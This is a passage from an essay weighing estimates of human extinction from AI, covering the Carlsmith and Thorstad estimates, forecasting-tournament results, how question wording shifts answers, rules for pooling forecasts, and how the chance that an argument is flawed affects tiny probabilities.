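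Soares objected that Carlsmith lists the things that must go wrong for a disaster, when we could instead list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there were six of those, each with a 90 percent chance if the earlier ones happen, the chance of survival would be 53 percent. Someone with consistent beliefs would get the same estimate from either list. The choice probably does affect most estimates in practice, because people avoid answers close to 0 or 100 percent, and multiplying moderate answers makes the final outcome on either list look unlikely.

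The six premises also leave out disasters that happen in other ways, so the Alignment Newsletter describes the product of Carlsmith's probabilities as a lower bound. Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who writes the newsletter, made his own estimate before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3 percent, which he then revised to about 4. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for the missing cases. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought this was still far too low, because it implied about 95 percent confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070. A year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

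These arithmetic corrections matter if the question is whether the risk is 5 or 10 percent, but they are too small to close the gap between Carlsmith's first estimate and Thorstad's, which is 250,000 times lower. Closing that gap requires arguing about the aims of AI systems.

Errors can also make the product too high, by a factor of 64 if each of six estimates is double what it should be. titotal observes that multiplying several independent errors tends to spread the results over many powers of ten, so we should expect careful people who use this method to disagree enormously.

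In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates tries to include this uncertainty in the calculation. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6 percent, but he warns that "means are misleading" when the inputs are so uncertain, because a few bad possibilities can pull the average far above the typical result. That is a fair warning about how to picture the risk, but the average is still the right number for a decision by expected value. Someone who is 90 percent sure that AI can't possibly destroy us, and who otherwise puts the risk at 4 percent, will sincerely say that the danger is probably imaginary, yet their overall probability of catastrophe is 0.4 percent.

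### People who refuse to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that nobody has a good enough basis for any figure, including 1 in 5 million, and that governments shouldn't rely on such figures.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. The nearest comparisons for AI extinction are animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, which Narayanan and Kapoor say are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Asteroids are an exception among existential risks, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a large one should happen. No similar theory exists for AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

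A good track record doesn't help much, in their view, because ordinary forecasting scores can't detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never says less than 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95 percent confident that the better forecaster had the higher score under a logarithmic scoring rule. With the Brier score, another common rule, each would have to make about a trillion.

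Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough to matter. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1 percent, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. So researchers could test whether superforecasters exaggerate small risks in general, but they would still have to assume that the result applied to AI, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute.

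They also list reasons why the estimates may be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. The logarithmic scoring rule gives forecasters an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, but almost no penalty for assigning 1 percent to something with a one in a million chance. A forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk is therefore safer giving a number near the top of their range. This applies less to the tournament's forecasts for 2100, because the institute used reciprocal scoring for those.

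Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare and unique events are useful, including for policy. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most worried famous AI researchers, is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. Axios reports that his estimate is 10 to 20 percent, but that he says anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

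If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, skeptics' estimates are not evidence that the risk is too large to be Pascalian, and people who say the probability is tiny have no evidence either. Someone who can't tell 1 percent from 1 in a million can't say whether the risk is above or below a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor do compare some AI safety arguments to Pascal's wager, but they object to the stakes. They say that someone who gives extinction an unfathomably large negative value will make it everyone's top priority, whatever the probability.

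Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. A reader commented under their essay that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, so policies should turn out well in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates and their opponents don't. That principle about who has to persuade whom in a democracy doesn't make the risk any smaller, and it has little bearing on a donor deciding what to do with their own money.

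### What could "credible" mean?

The numerical reply, that every estimate is above the thresholds, is false unless there is a reason to ignore the lowest forecasts. Forecasts of zero are the easiest to dismiss, because a forecaster can't rationally be certain. That reason also rules out forecasts of exactly 100 percent, but not a forecast of 1 in 100 billion.

Judging credibility by forecasting skill doesn't help the reply, because superforecasters made six of the seven zero forecasts. Requiring expertise in AI would exclude many of the superforecasters but not LeCun. If a credible estimate needs an explicit argument, Thorstad's is one of the most credible available, because he gave a probability for every step. If it needs hard evidence, no estimate qualifies, including 0.38 percent. titotal shows how little even good data can settle by extending a trend from over 13,000 terrorist attacks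 to an attack that kills everyone. The trend gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years, but a very slight downward curve in the line would make the result at least a thousand times smaller.

The "lowest credible estimate" depends on whose forecasts we use and how many we drop from each end. If we drop a tenth of the 163 tournament forecasts from each end, the rest run from about 1 in a million to 37 percent. If we drop a quarter from each end of the AI experts' answers, the rest run from 0.25 to 12 percent. For the superforecasters, the same cut leaves a lowest figure too small to see on a graph.

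Self-doubt is the only test that affects the low and high estimates differently. Suppose Thorstad allows a 1 percent chance that his reasons for the two very small answers are wrong, and that if they are, Carlsmith's 40 percent is right for both premises. His total then rises from 1 in 5 million to about 7 in 100,000, more than 300 times higher. The same doubt hardly changes Hinton's 10 to 20 percent. It lowers the highest estimate, the 99.99 percent that Axios quotes from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, only to about 99 percent.

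Allowing for doubt can be taken too far, which titotal calls "humility bias". He imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5 percent chance of a massive eruption in the next 50 years, about 700 times too high. Nobody has to give a 1 percent chance to every disaster they can't rule out. But Thorstad's argument is about machines that don't exist yet, and for his total to stay at 1 in 5 million, he would have to give Carlsmith's view of those two premises less than about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being right. That is a lot of confidence to have in a philosophical argument, even before he considers how much weight to give the experts who disagree with him. With 1 percent doubt, his estimate is 70 times Lewis's threshold, a little below Buffon's, and about 50 times smaller than 0.38 percent.

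## Do the numbers depend on how the question is asked?

Nearly everyone who has estimated the chance of human extinction from AI has answered in percentages. When the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked members of the public for odds and showed them some familiar risks for comparison, without giving them new evidence about AI, their median estimate fell by a factor of about 600,000.

### The same people, asked twice

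As a comparison for the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 2 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100 and 5 percent for extinction from any cause. Both figures were between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says his first thought was that the tournament might have been unnecessary, since the institute could have asked random people online instead.

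The institute then went back to people from the same sample and showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to estimate the chance of human extinction by choosing X in "1 in X".

| Public's median, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with reference risks | Size of the fall |
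|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |

The 2 percent estimate is above every proposed threshold for a Pascalian probability. One in 30 million is below Lewis's threshold of 1 in a million but above Tarsney's 1 in a billion. For comparison, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of AI extinction fell only from 0.5 to 0.38 percent during four months of argument.

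The risk from AI relative to the risk from all causes hardly changed. The public's median estimate for AI was two-fifths of their median estimate for all causes when they answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but people may have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, even if they had almost no idea what number to give it.

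### Percentages or reference risks?

The institute changed the format of the answer and the information beside it at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change caused the fall.

Asking for percentages may have pushed people's answers up. We mostly see percentages in forecasts of rain or elections, where the interesting values lie between about 5 and 95, and we see odds like 1 in a million in connection with lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is barely possible might write "1 percent" because it is the smallest number they ordinarily use. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. A New York Times podcast asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger remembers it, she said that she had to be an optimist, and then put the chance at about 15 percent.

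But a preference for whole numbers can't be the full explanation. In the percentage survey, the public's median estimate for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001 percent, so at least half of those respondents were willing to write a very small decimal when the date was close.

The reference list may instead have pulled the answers down. A list that runs from a coin toss to the chance of becoming president suggests that the questioner expects some very small answers, and human extinction seems to belong near the bottom. The institute tested this by asking the public again with a list that left out the smallest risks. Several people then chose the lowest number on the new list. Karger wasn't sure how to interpret this. These people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they might just have been trying to say they thought the risk was very low.

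Research on weather forecasts gives some reason to suspect the list more than the format. According to *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues found that matching a forecast to the decision people had to make mattered much more than whether it used probabilities or frequencies. In a later experiment, people understood a forecast better as "10 percent" than as "1 time in 10", although earlier research had found the opposite. But understanding someone else's weather forecast is much easier than coming up with a number for human extinction, so the format could still matter a lot here.

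To separate the two effects, researchers could show one group the same rare events as percentages (0.0003 percent for lightning, 0.00001 percent for becoming president). They could ask another group for "1 in X" estimates beside a list of common events, such as rolling a five with a die. If the first group's estimates fell and the second group's didn't, the list of rare events would be responsible.

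Even that wouldn't show which estimates were closer to the truth, because a reference risk can make an answer more accurate as well as less. Karger demonstrated this by asking his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and raised her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 50,000.

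The comparison helped Rodriguez because she knew something about how stings and lightning compare. It's much less clear how anyone would compare lightning with an AI that doesn't exist yet. Karger expects reference risks will generally improve people's estimates of small probabilities, but he says researchers don't know whether they do.

### What if the answer only means "very unlikely"?

On either explanation, some of the people who answered "2 percent" or "1 in 30 million" may have believed only that extinction is very unlikely. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), which describes a method for questioning experts who must supply many probabilities, notes that most people are more comfortable expressing likelihood in words than in numbers. The method therefore puts words and numbers side by side on one scale. That works well for everyday probabilities, but "very unlikely" could cover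 both 1 in 50 and 1 in 30 million, and the dispute about Pascal's mugging depends on the difference.

The reply from the numbers compares a forecaster's estimate with a threshold. This makes sense only if the forecaster would give a similar estimate if the question were asked differently. If someone answers 1 in 50 when asked one way and 1 in 30 million when asked another, neither answer shows whether they believe the risk is above or below Lewis's threshold.

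The public's 2 percent therefore gives the reply almost no support. But the reply usually relies on superforecasters, and the question format might have affected their answers much less. The table shows how much the format would have to have inflated their 0.38 percent for their real belief to be as low as each threshold.

| If the format inflated the estimate by a factor of | The underlying belief would be | Comparison |
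|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 in 10,000 | Buffon's threshold |
| 3,800 | 1 in a million | Lewis's threshold |
| 600,000 | about 1 in 160 million | The same fall as the public's |
| 3.8 million | 1 in a billion | Tarsney's rough figure |

A factor of 38 is much smaller than the public's 600,000. If the way the question is asked inflated superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 600, a thousandth of its effect on the public, their real belief would be about 1 in 160,000, which is below Buffon's threshold but above Lewis's.

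### Would superforecasters have changed their answers?

A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the public's shift had surprised everyone there, but expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants. Most of the experts already had views about the risks, so the wording was less likely to influence them. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and should notice that 0.1 percent and 1 in 1,000 are the same number.

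This is plausible, but people with experience of probability can still misjudge it. In an experiment published in 1948, Preston and Baratta found that participants overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. The pattern also appeared among academics in mathematics, statistics and psychology, most of them professors.

The superforecasters' own answers provide better evidence. Their medians included 0.0001 percent for AI extinction by 2030 and 0.0043 percent for extinction from natural causes by 2100, and at least a tenth of them put AI extinction by 2100 below 1 in 5 million. They evidently knew how to write a tiny probability as a percentage. It's hard to believe that a typical superforecaster who wrote 0.38 percent for one question and a figure about 90 or even 3,800 times smaller for another meant only "very unlikely" by both. They might still have misjudged the size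 of the gap.

Garfinkel's 0.4 percent also supports taking figures of this size seriously, because he got it by multiplying six probabilities between 15 and 80 percent, a range people have more practice with. Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues for this reason recommended diagrams that divide an event into conditional steps, to slow its "descent" into very small probabilities. The method has its own biases, but it doesn't depend on whether a person hears 0.4 percent as large or small.

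None of this is a direct test. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried the reference risks on superforecasters or experts, though it might in future, so the 2022 estimates came without any check on how much the format had affected them. Judging by the superforecasters' other answers, it seems unlikely that the format inflated their median by a factor of thousands, as it must have for a corrected median to fall to Lewis's threshold, but a factor of 38 is harder to rule out.

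### How researchers are trying to measure small probabilities

Psychologists have known since at least the 1970s that people's estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable. We mostly ignore very unlikely events in ordinary life, but we tend to give them too much weight once somebody asks us to think about them. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, call this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking for the estimate changes it. (XPT is the institute's abbreviation for the tournament.) If they are right, asking someone about human extinction may raise their estimate of its probability, whatever format they answer in.

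The post describes testing good forecasters by checking whether their judgements of very small probabilities contradict each other, or by asking them about simulated worlds in which the true probabilities are known. The institute was also testing new ways of asking. One possibility it suggested was to have forecasters say only whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, the risk of being struck by lightning.

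Karger told Rodriguez about a large experiment on low and middling probabilities, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. Its early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. But the team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up.

Researchers can measure accuracy in such experiments by asking about deaths from lightning or falling fridges, for which good records exist. To get closer to a question about AI, Karger suggests adding uncertainty gradually. For example, they could ask for the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now, when technology may have changed the risk. Existing records would still help somewhat. Nobody has comparable records for human extinction, so at some point researchers would have to assume that a method that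 works for lightning also works for AI.

Commenters on the 2023 post proposed some easier improvements. Stan Pinsent suggested asking first for the order of magnitude (is it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000?) and then for a more exact figure. This would make people think about the number of zeros, which matters most when the answer will be compared with a threshold. He also suggested showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise. Somebody who gives 1 percent to a biological catastrophe and 0.8 percent to a natural pandemic might not realise that they have attributed four-fifths of the biological risk to natural pandemics.

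Pinsent thought that errors would usually make a risk look too large. We rarely think about events as unlikely as 1 in 100 million, so someone who believes a probability is that small may well write 1 in 100,000, while the opposite mistake should be rare. If so, a median will tend to be too high. The institute's post mentions that some people favor more caution and would treat the smaller probability as though it were the larger if forecasters can't tell the two apart. That may be sensible for a government deciding whether to allow a dangerous technology, but it can't show that the probability is above a threshold.

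Forecasters may also have pictured the wrong event. The tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors requires the death of about 99.99994 percent of humanity. Grilo, who analysed the spread of the forecasts, guessed in a comment that many people were estimating the chance of losing between 99 and 99.99 percent. A loss of 99.99 percent would leave about 800,000 people alive, which he thought was much more likely than the population falling to 5,000. He proposed asking about several death tolls, and expected this to lower the estimates for extinction.

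### Lists, boxes and answers that add up to 100

Surveys that don't ask for a free-form number have similar problems. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44 percent of respondents said that AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to cause the end of the human race. The poll gave no deadline, so its result is hard to compare with the public's estimate of 2 percent by 2100, but "somewhat likely" still sounds like far more than 2 percent.

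Whether a survey offers a list of options also matters. Rethink Priorities (2024) discusses a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, which asked people to name in their own words the three most likely causes of extinction by 2100. About 7 percent of American and 11 percent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. People answering an open question name dangers they already have in mind, while a list can prompt them to choose one they had never considered. Respondents who didn't mention AI wouldn't necessarily say that it couldn't cause extinction.

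Grace's surveys also make very small probabilities awkward to report, because one question has researchers divide 100 percent among several outcomes, down to "extremely bad". A researcher who thinks the worst outcome has a 1 in a million chance has to type 0.0001 and make the other answers add up to 99.9999. It is much easier to type 0, which means the outcome is impossible, or 1, which is ten thousand times too high.

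Respondents may also give the worst outcome more probability when it is listed as a separate option. Karger and colleagues warned about "sub-additivity", in which people give a set of outcomes a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts when judging each one separately. For example, someone might put the chance of a war in the next three years below the total of their estimates for each year. Similarly, a researcher might give "extremely bad" more probability as a separate option than as part of a broader "bad" one. Requiring the answers to add up to 100 doesn't prevent this, because the extra probability can come from the other options.

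This probably isn't the main reason for the researchers' median of 5 percent. Grace also asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, without requiring several answers to add up, and the 2023 median was also 5 percent. But both questions used percentages, so their agreement doesn't rule out the effect that the public experiment may have found.

Percentages that add up to 100 may not be probabilities. The institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of the panel's members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It at first reported these shares as the probabilities of the three scenarios. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) explains that a predicted vote share is different from a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. The institute changed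 the wording of its report after this criticism.

### An audience before and after a talk

The Harvard survey from March 2026 shows how much people's estimates can change after they hear an argument, even when the question stays the same. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

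Kestin and Soares found that the median answer among the 89 people who took both surveys rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard "a little" about it, 9 raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the 10 who described themselves as experts, nobody raised their estimate and 2 lowered theirs, though that is too few people to show a trend. The newcomers may have learned something, or felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The survey's anonymity would have reduced that pressure but not removed it. Either way, a person whose estimate rises after an hour of mostly one speaker's case probably didn't have a very firm estimate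 to begin with.

We can't tell from the study whether anyone in the audience thought the risk was Pascalian, because respondents had to choose one of seven ranges and the lowest was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)". That range includes Buffon's threshold, Monton's threshold, zero and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Kestin and Soares counted every answer in it as 2.5 percent when they calculated the means, so they treated someone who thought AI extinction was impossible as giving it a 1 in 40 chance.

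The labels on the other ranges may have influenced people too. The label for 20 to 40 percent was "possible but unlikely". Plenty of people would also describe a risk of 1 in 1,000 that way, and any of them who chose by the label rather than the numbers would have reported a probability at least 200 times higher than the one they had in mind.

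## Does the reply assume the estimates that objectors dispute?

Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is wildly improbable could ask why other people's estimates should matter, even if the wording of the question didn't affect them. An argument *begs the question* if it relies on a premise that nobody would grant unless they already accepted the conclusion. "The risk isn't tiny, because it's 5 percent" seems to do this, since an objector who thinks the risk is tiny doesn't accept the 5 percent estimate.

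In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, an effective altruist research group, published a calculator to help people decide how much to worry about AI. Users chose the chance of dangerous superintelligence within a century from a menu that ran from 90 percent down to 0.01 percent. Several people complained that they couldn't go lower, including one who put the chance of even human-level AI this century at maybe 1 in a million or less. The lowest option happens to equal Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so users couldn't choose a chance below that threshold.

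### Whose estimate does the reply use?

Defenders accused of falling for a Pascal's mugging often reply that they put the risk at 10 percent. This reply does beg the question against an objector who puts the risk at 1 in a billion, because it contradicts the objector's estimate without arguing against it.

But the charge can also mean that people who work on AI risk are betting on what they themselves think is a minute chance. In that case their own estimate is what matters, and stating it fully answers the charge. Someone who carries an umbrella in the desert because they expect a 60 percent chance of rain badly overestimates the chance, but they aren't gambling on a tiny probability. Wiblin's 2015 post is fair because he was describing what people in the field believed.

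A defender can instead use the objector's figure. Lewis sometimes hears people say that working on a risk would mean falling for Pascal's wager, because they put its probability at only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. One in 1,000 is ten times Buffon's threshold and a thousand times Lewis's. Because the objector supplied the number, the defender assumes nothing about AI that the objector disputes. The objector can still argue that the work costs too much or won't help, but can't call the risk Pascalian.

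This argument is sound, but few of the people who most need persuading have such an estimate. It doesn't work against Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million, at least by Lewis's standard, or against the six superforecasters who answered zero.

To persuade objectors who dispute the estimates, a defender has to argue that they should give some weight to what other people think. Price (2023) relies on this premise in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He grants that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection to this principle, but says it isn't relevant to AI, "where claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny".

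Some leading AI scientists do claim that, and Price mentions Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Price also says that other major figures in the field disagree. So an objector who rejects these claims needs a reason to give them weight.

Price's reason is that the two sides don't have the same burden of proof. An emergency room treats many false alarms as possible heart attacks, because missing a real one is much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price thinks wrongly dismissing a risk to the whole species would be the worst mistake of all, so the case for dismissing it must be exceedingly strong. He suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI.

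This argument is circular when used against the Pascal's mugging objection. The objector denies that raising the stakes can keep lowering, without limit, how probable a risk must be before we act on it, because a mugger could then lower that threshold as far as he liked by naming a bigger number. Price seems to see the problem, since he says that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, which leaves the reply depending entirely on that expertise.

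### The charge can beg the question too

A critic who calls work on AI risk a Pascal's mugging without giving a reason to think the probability is tiny assumes what defenders deny. Matthews had a reason, because people he met at the conference told him the chance could be as small as he liked. A critic who makes the same charge against someone who puts the risk at 5 percent needs a different reason.

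A large stake isn't a reason to dismiss an argument, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2009, and neither is a resemblance to religion. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay that defends very low estimates, compares the case for higher ones to theology. It suggests that a billion-dollar political campaign about the original Pascal's wager might at least be more honest. The comparison is fair only if AI catastrophe has as little evidence behind it as the wager's God, and the two sides disagree about that. It therefore adds nothing to the essay's direct arguments for low probabilities.

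### How much does a little weight change?

Suppose an objector puts the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 1 in a billion, but agrees to give 5 percent weight to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent. They still have to choose a rule for combining the two estimates.

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

0.95 × 0.000000001 + 0.05 × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00019

This is about 1 in 5,000, nearly twice Buffon's threshold. Lowering the objector's own estimate to zero would barely change the result.

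The other common rule is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates after raising each to the power of its weight:

0.000000001^0.95 × 0.0038^0.05 ≈ 0.000000002

This is about 2 in a billion, so the objector has barely moved. The rule in effect averages the number of zeros in each estimate instead of the estimates themselves. (Strictly, we should also rescale the result so that the chances of extinction and survival add up to 1, but that makes no visible difference here.)

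| Weight on the superforecasters | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 860 million |
| 5% | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 470 million |
| 20% | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 48 million |
| 50% | 1 in 530 | 1 in 510,000 |

An objector who uses the average has to give the superforecasters a weight of less than about 0.03 percent, or 1 in 3,800, to stay below Lewis's threshold of 1 in a million. If the objector uses the geometric mean instead, that weight can be as high as 45 percent.

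The choice of rule matters more than the choice of weight. The average is right when the weight is the chance that the other estimate is correct. Suppose one urn has a single red ball in a billion and another has 38 red balls in every 10,000. If there's a 5 percent chance that you are drawing from the second urn, then by the laws of probability your chance of drawing red is about 1 in 5,000, and anyone who bets at 2 in a billion will lose money.

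The geometric mean is more attractive when everyone is guessing at the same quantity and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If one engineer thinks a valve fails once in 100 uses and another thinks once in 10,000, the geometric mean is once in 1,000, a natural compromise. The average is about once in 200, and nearly all of it comes from the more pessimistic engineer's estimate. The geometric mean therefore limits the influence of anyone who exaggerates upwards. It also gives the same answer whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling their estimates, which an average with fixed weights generally doesn't.

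The geometric mean has serious faults of its own. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, however little weight that answer has, so the geometric mean of all the superforecasters' estimates would be zero. It also brings back the problem of slicing a risk into parts. Suppose two people both put the risk by 2100 at 1.1 percent, but one expects 1 percentage point before 2050 and 0.1 after, and the other expects the reverse. The geometric means for the two periods add up to only about 0.6 percent, while the arithmetic means add up to 1.1.

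An objector might reasonably say that the urns misrepresent their doubts. They may think that if 1 in a billion is wrong, the right figure is probably 1 in 100 million and very unlikely to be near 0.38 percent. In that case, 5 percent is too much weight to give the superforecasters. But to keep their average below Lewis's threshold, the objector still has to be more than 99.97 percent sure that the right figure isn't around 0.38 percent.

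The average can also give too much influence to people who deserve none. The mugger is certain that he will pay, so his estimate is 100 percent. Anyone who gives him a weight of 1 in a million ends up with a probability of at least 1 in a million. He deserves far less weight than that, because nothing suggests he is reliable. An objector who wants to treat the superforecasters the same way has to show that they are nearly as untrustworthy as the mugger.

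### The chance that the reasoning is flawed

Even an objector who ignores everyone else has to allow for the possibility of their own mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. What the report really gives is the chance of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

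P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second half of the formula is then 1 in a million, and the overall probability is slightly higher, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The formula is an average weighted by the chance that the argument is sound. So an objector who prefers geometric means for combining different people's estimates can't use one here.

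A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also have serious flaws without being retracted. American physicists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Price notes that the engineers Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

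Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for instance by producing "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. One influential analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. The argument did contain a mistake. Physicists had inferred that the collider was safe because natural collisions in space hadn't destroyed the Earth or the Moon. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the mistake.

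*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of a later collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, almost all the remaining danger comes from the chance that such a calculation is wrong.

Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the Brookhaven argument and still put the risk at less than 1 in a trillion per year. A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't mean that the danger is real. The important number is P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what that number is for colliders.

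Suppose an objector thinks extinction from AI is nearly impossible because machines will never be much more capable than people, but allows a 1 percent chance that this is wrong. To keep their overall estimate below 1 in a million, they have to put the chance of extinction at less than 1 in 10,000 if machines do become that capable. Further arguments could support such a low estimate, for example that people would keep control of the machines, and that killing everyone is too hard even for a hostile superintelligence. If each of the three arguments has a 1 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million.

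This is how physicists argued that the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was safe. They argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would lack a property they need to be dangerous, and that if both arguments failed, similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that we can still see. Ord and colleagues think the combination is much stronger than any of its parts. This is harder to do for AI, because the arguments' failures aren't independent. If machines turn out far more capable than the objector expected, we should also be less sure that people can control them or survive an attack by them.

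### Does this make every wild story more probable?

Critics of Ord and colleagues worry that their argument proves too much. Nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so their argument may seem to imply that we should never drop one. Bostrom's Pascal faces the same problem. If he allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that his reasons for disbelieving the mugger are flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would pay if they are, his estimate of the chance that he'll be paid rises from 1 in 10 quadrillion to 1 in a million, and he again hands over his wallet.

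Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the expected losses cancel. This is close to Hiller and Hasan's answer to the mugger. It's a good reason not to let the probability affect what we do, but it doesn't change the probability that the formula gives.

A better reply is that P(X | not A) can itself be extremely small. A mugger could promise any number of happy days, from a vast range of magical sources and on a vast range of conditions. If we can list a billion stories of which at most one is true, their average probability can't be more than 1 in a billion, however fallible we are. By the same reasoning, someone can be almost certain that a named stranger won't win a lottery with a hundred million tickets. Ord and colleagues use lotteries to show that people can estimate probabilities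 below 1 in a million when they understand the system well enough.

AI extinction is less specific than the mugger's story. Many different sequences of events could lead to it, and companies are trying to build the machines that most of them require. An objector can still argue that it's very unlikely, but they will need reasons specific to AI, beyond the general point that wild stories are improbable.

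### How often are people wrong when they are almost certain?

A week after his reply to Matthews, Scott Alexander argued against the people who wanted lower options on the calculator's menu. He cited experiments in which people answered true-or-false trivia questions and said how sure they were. Those who said they were 99 percent sure were wrong about 20 percent of the time. Those who said they had only a 1 in a million chance of error were wrong about 5 percent of the time, or 50,000 times as often as they claimed.

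He also tried to show what a 1 in a million chance of error would mean for forecasts. A million predictions, at 25 a page, would fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. Someone who claims to be this confident that superintelligent AI won't arrive within a century should expect to be able to fill all those books with similar predictions about technology and get only one wrong. Ernest Rutherford got one such prediction wrong when he dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it.

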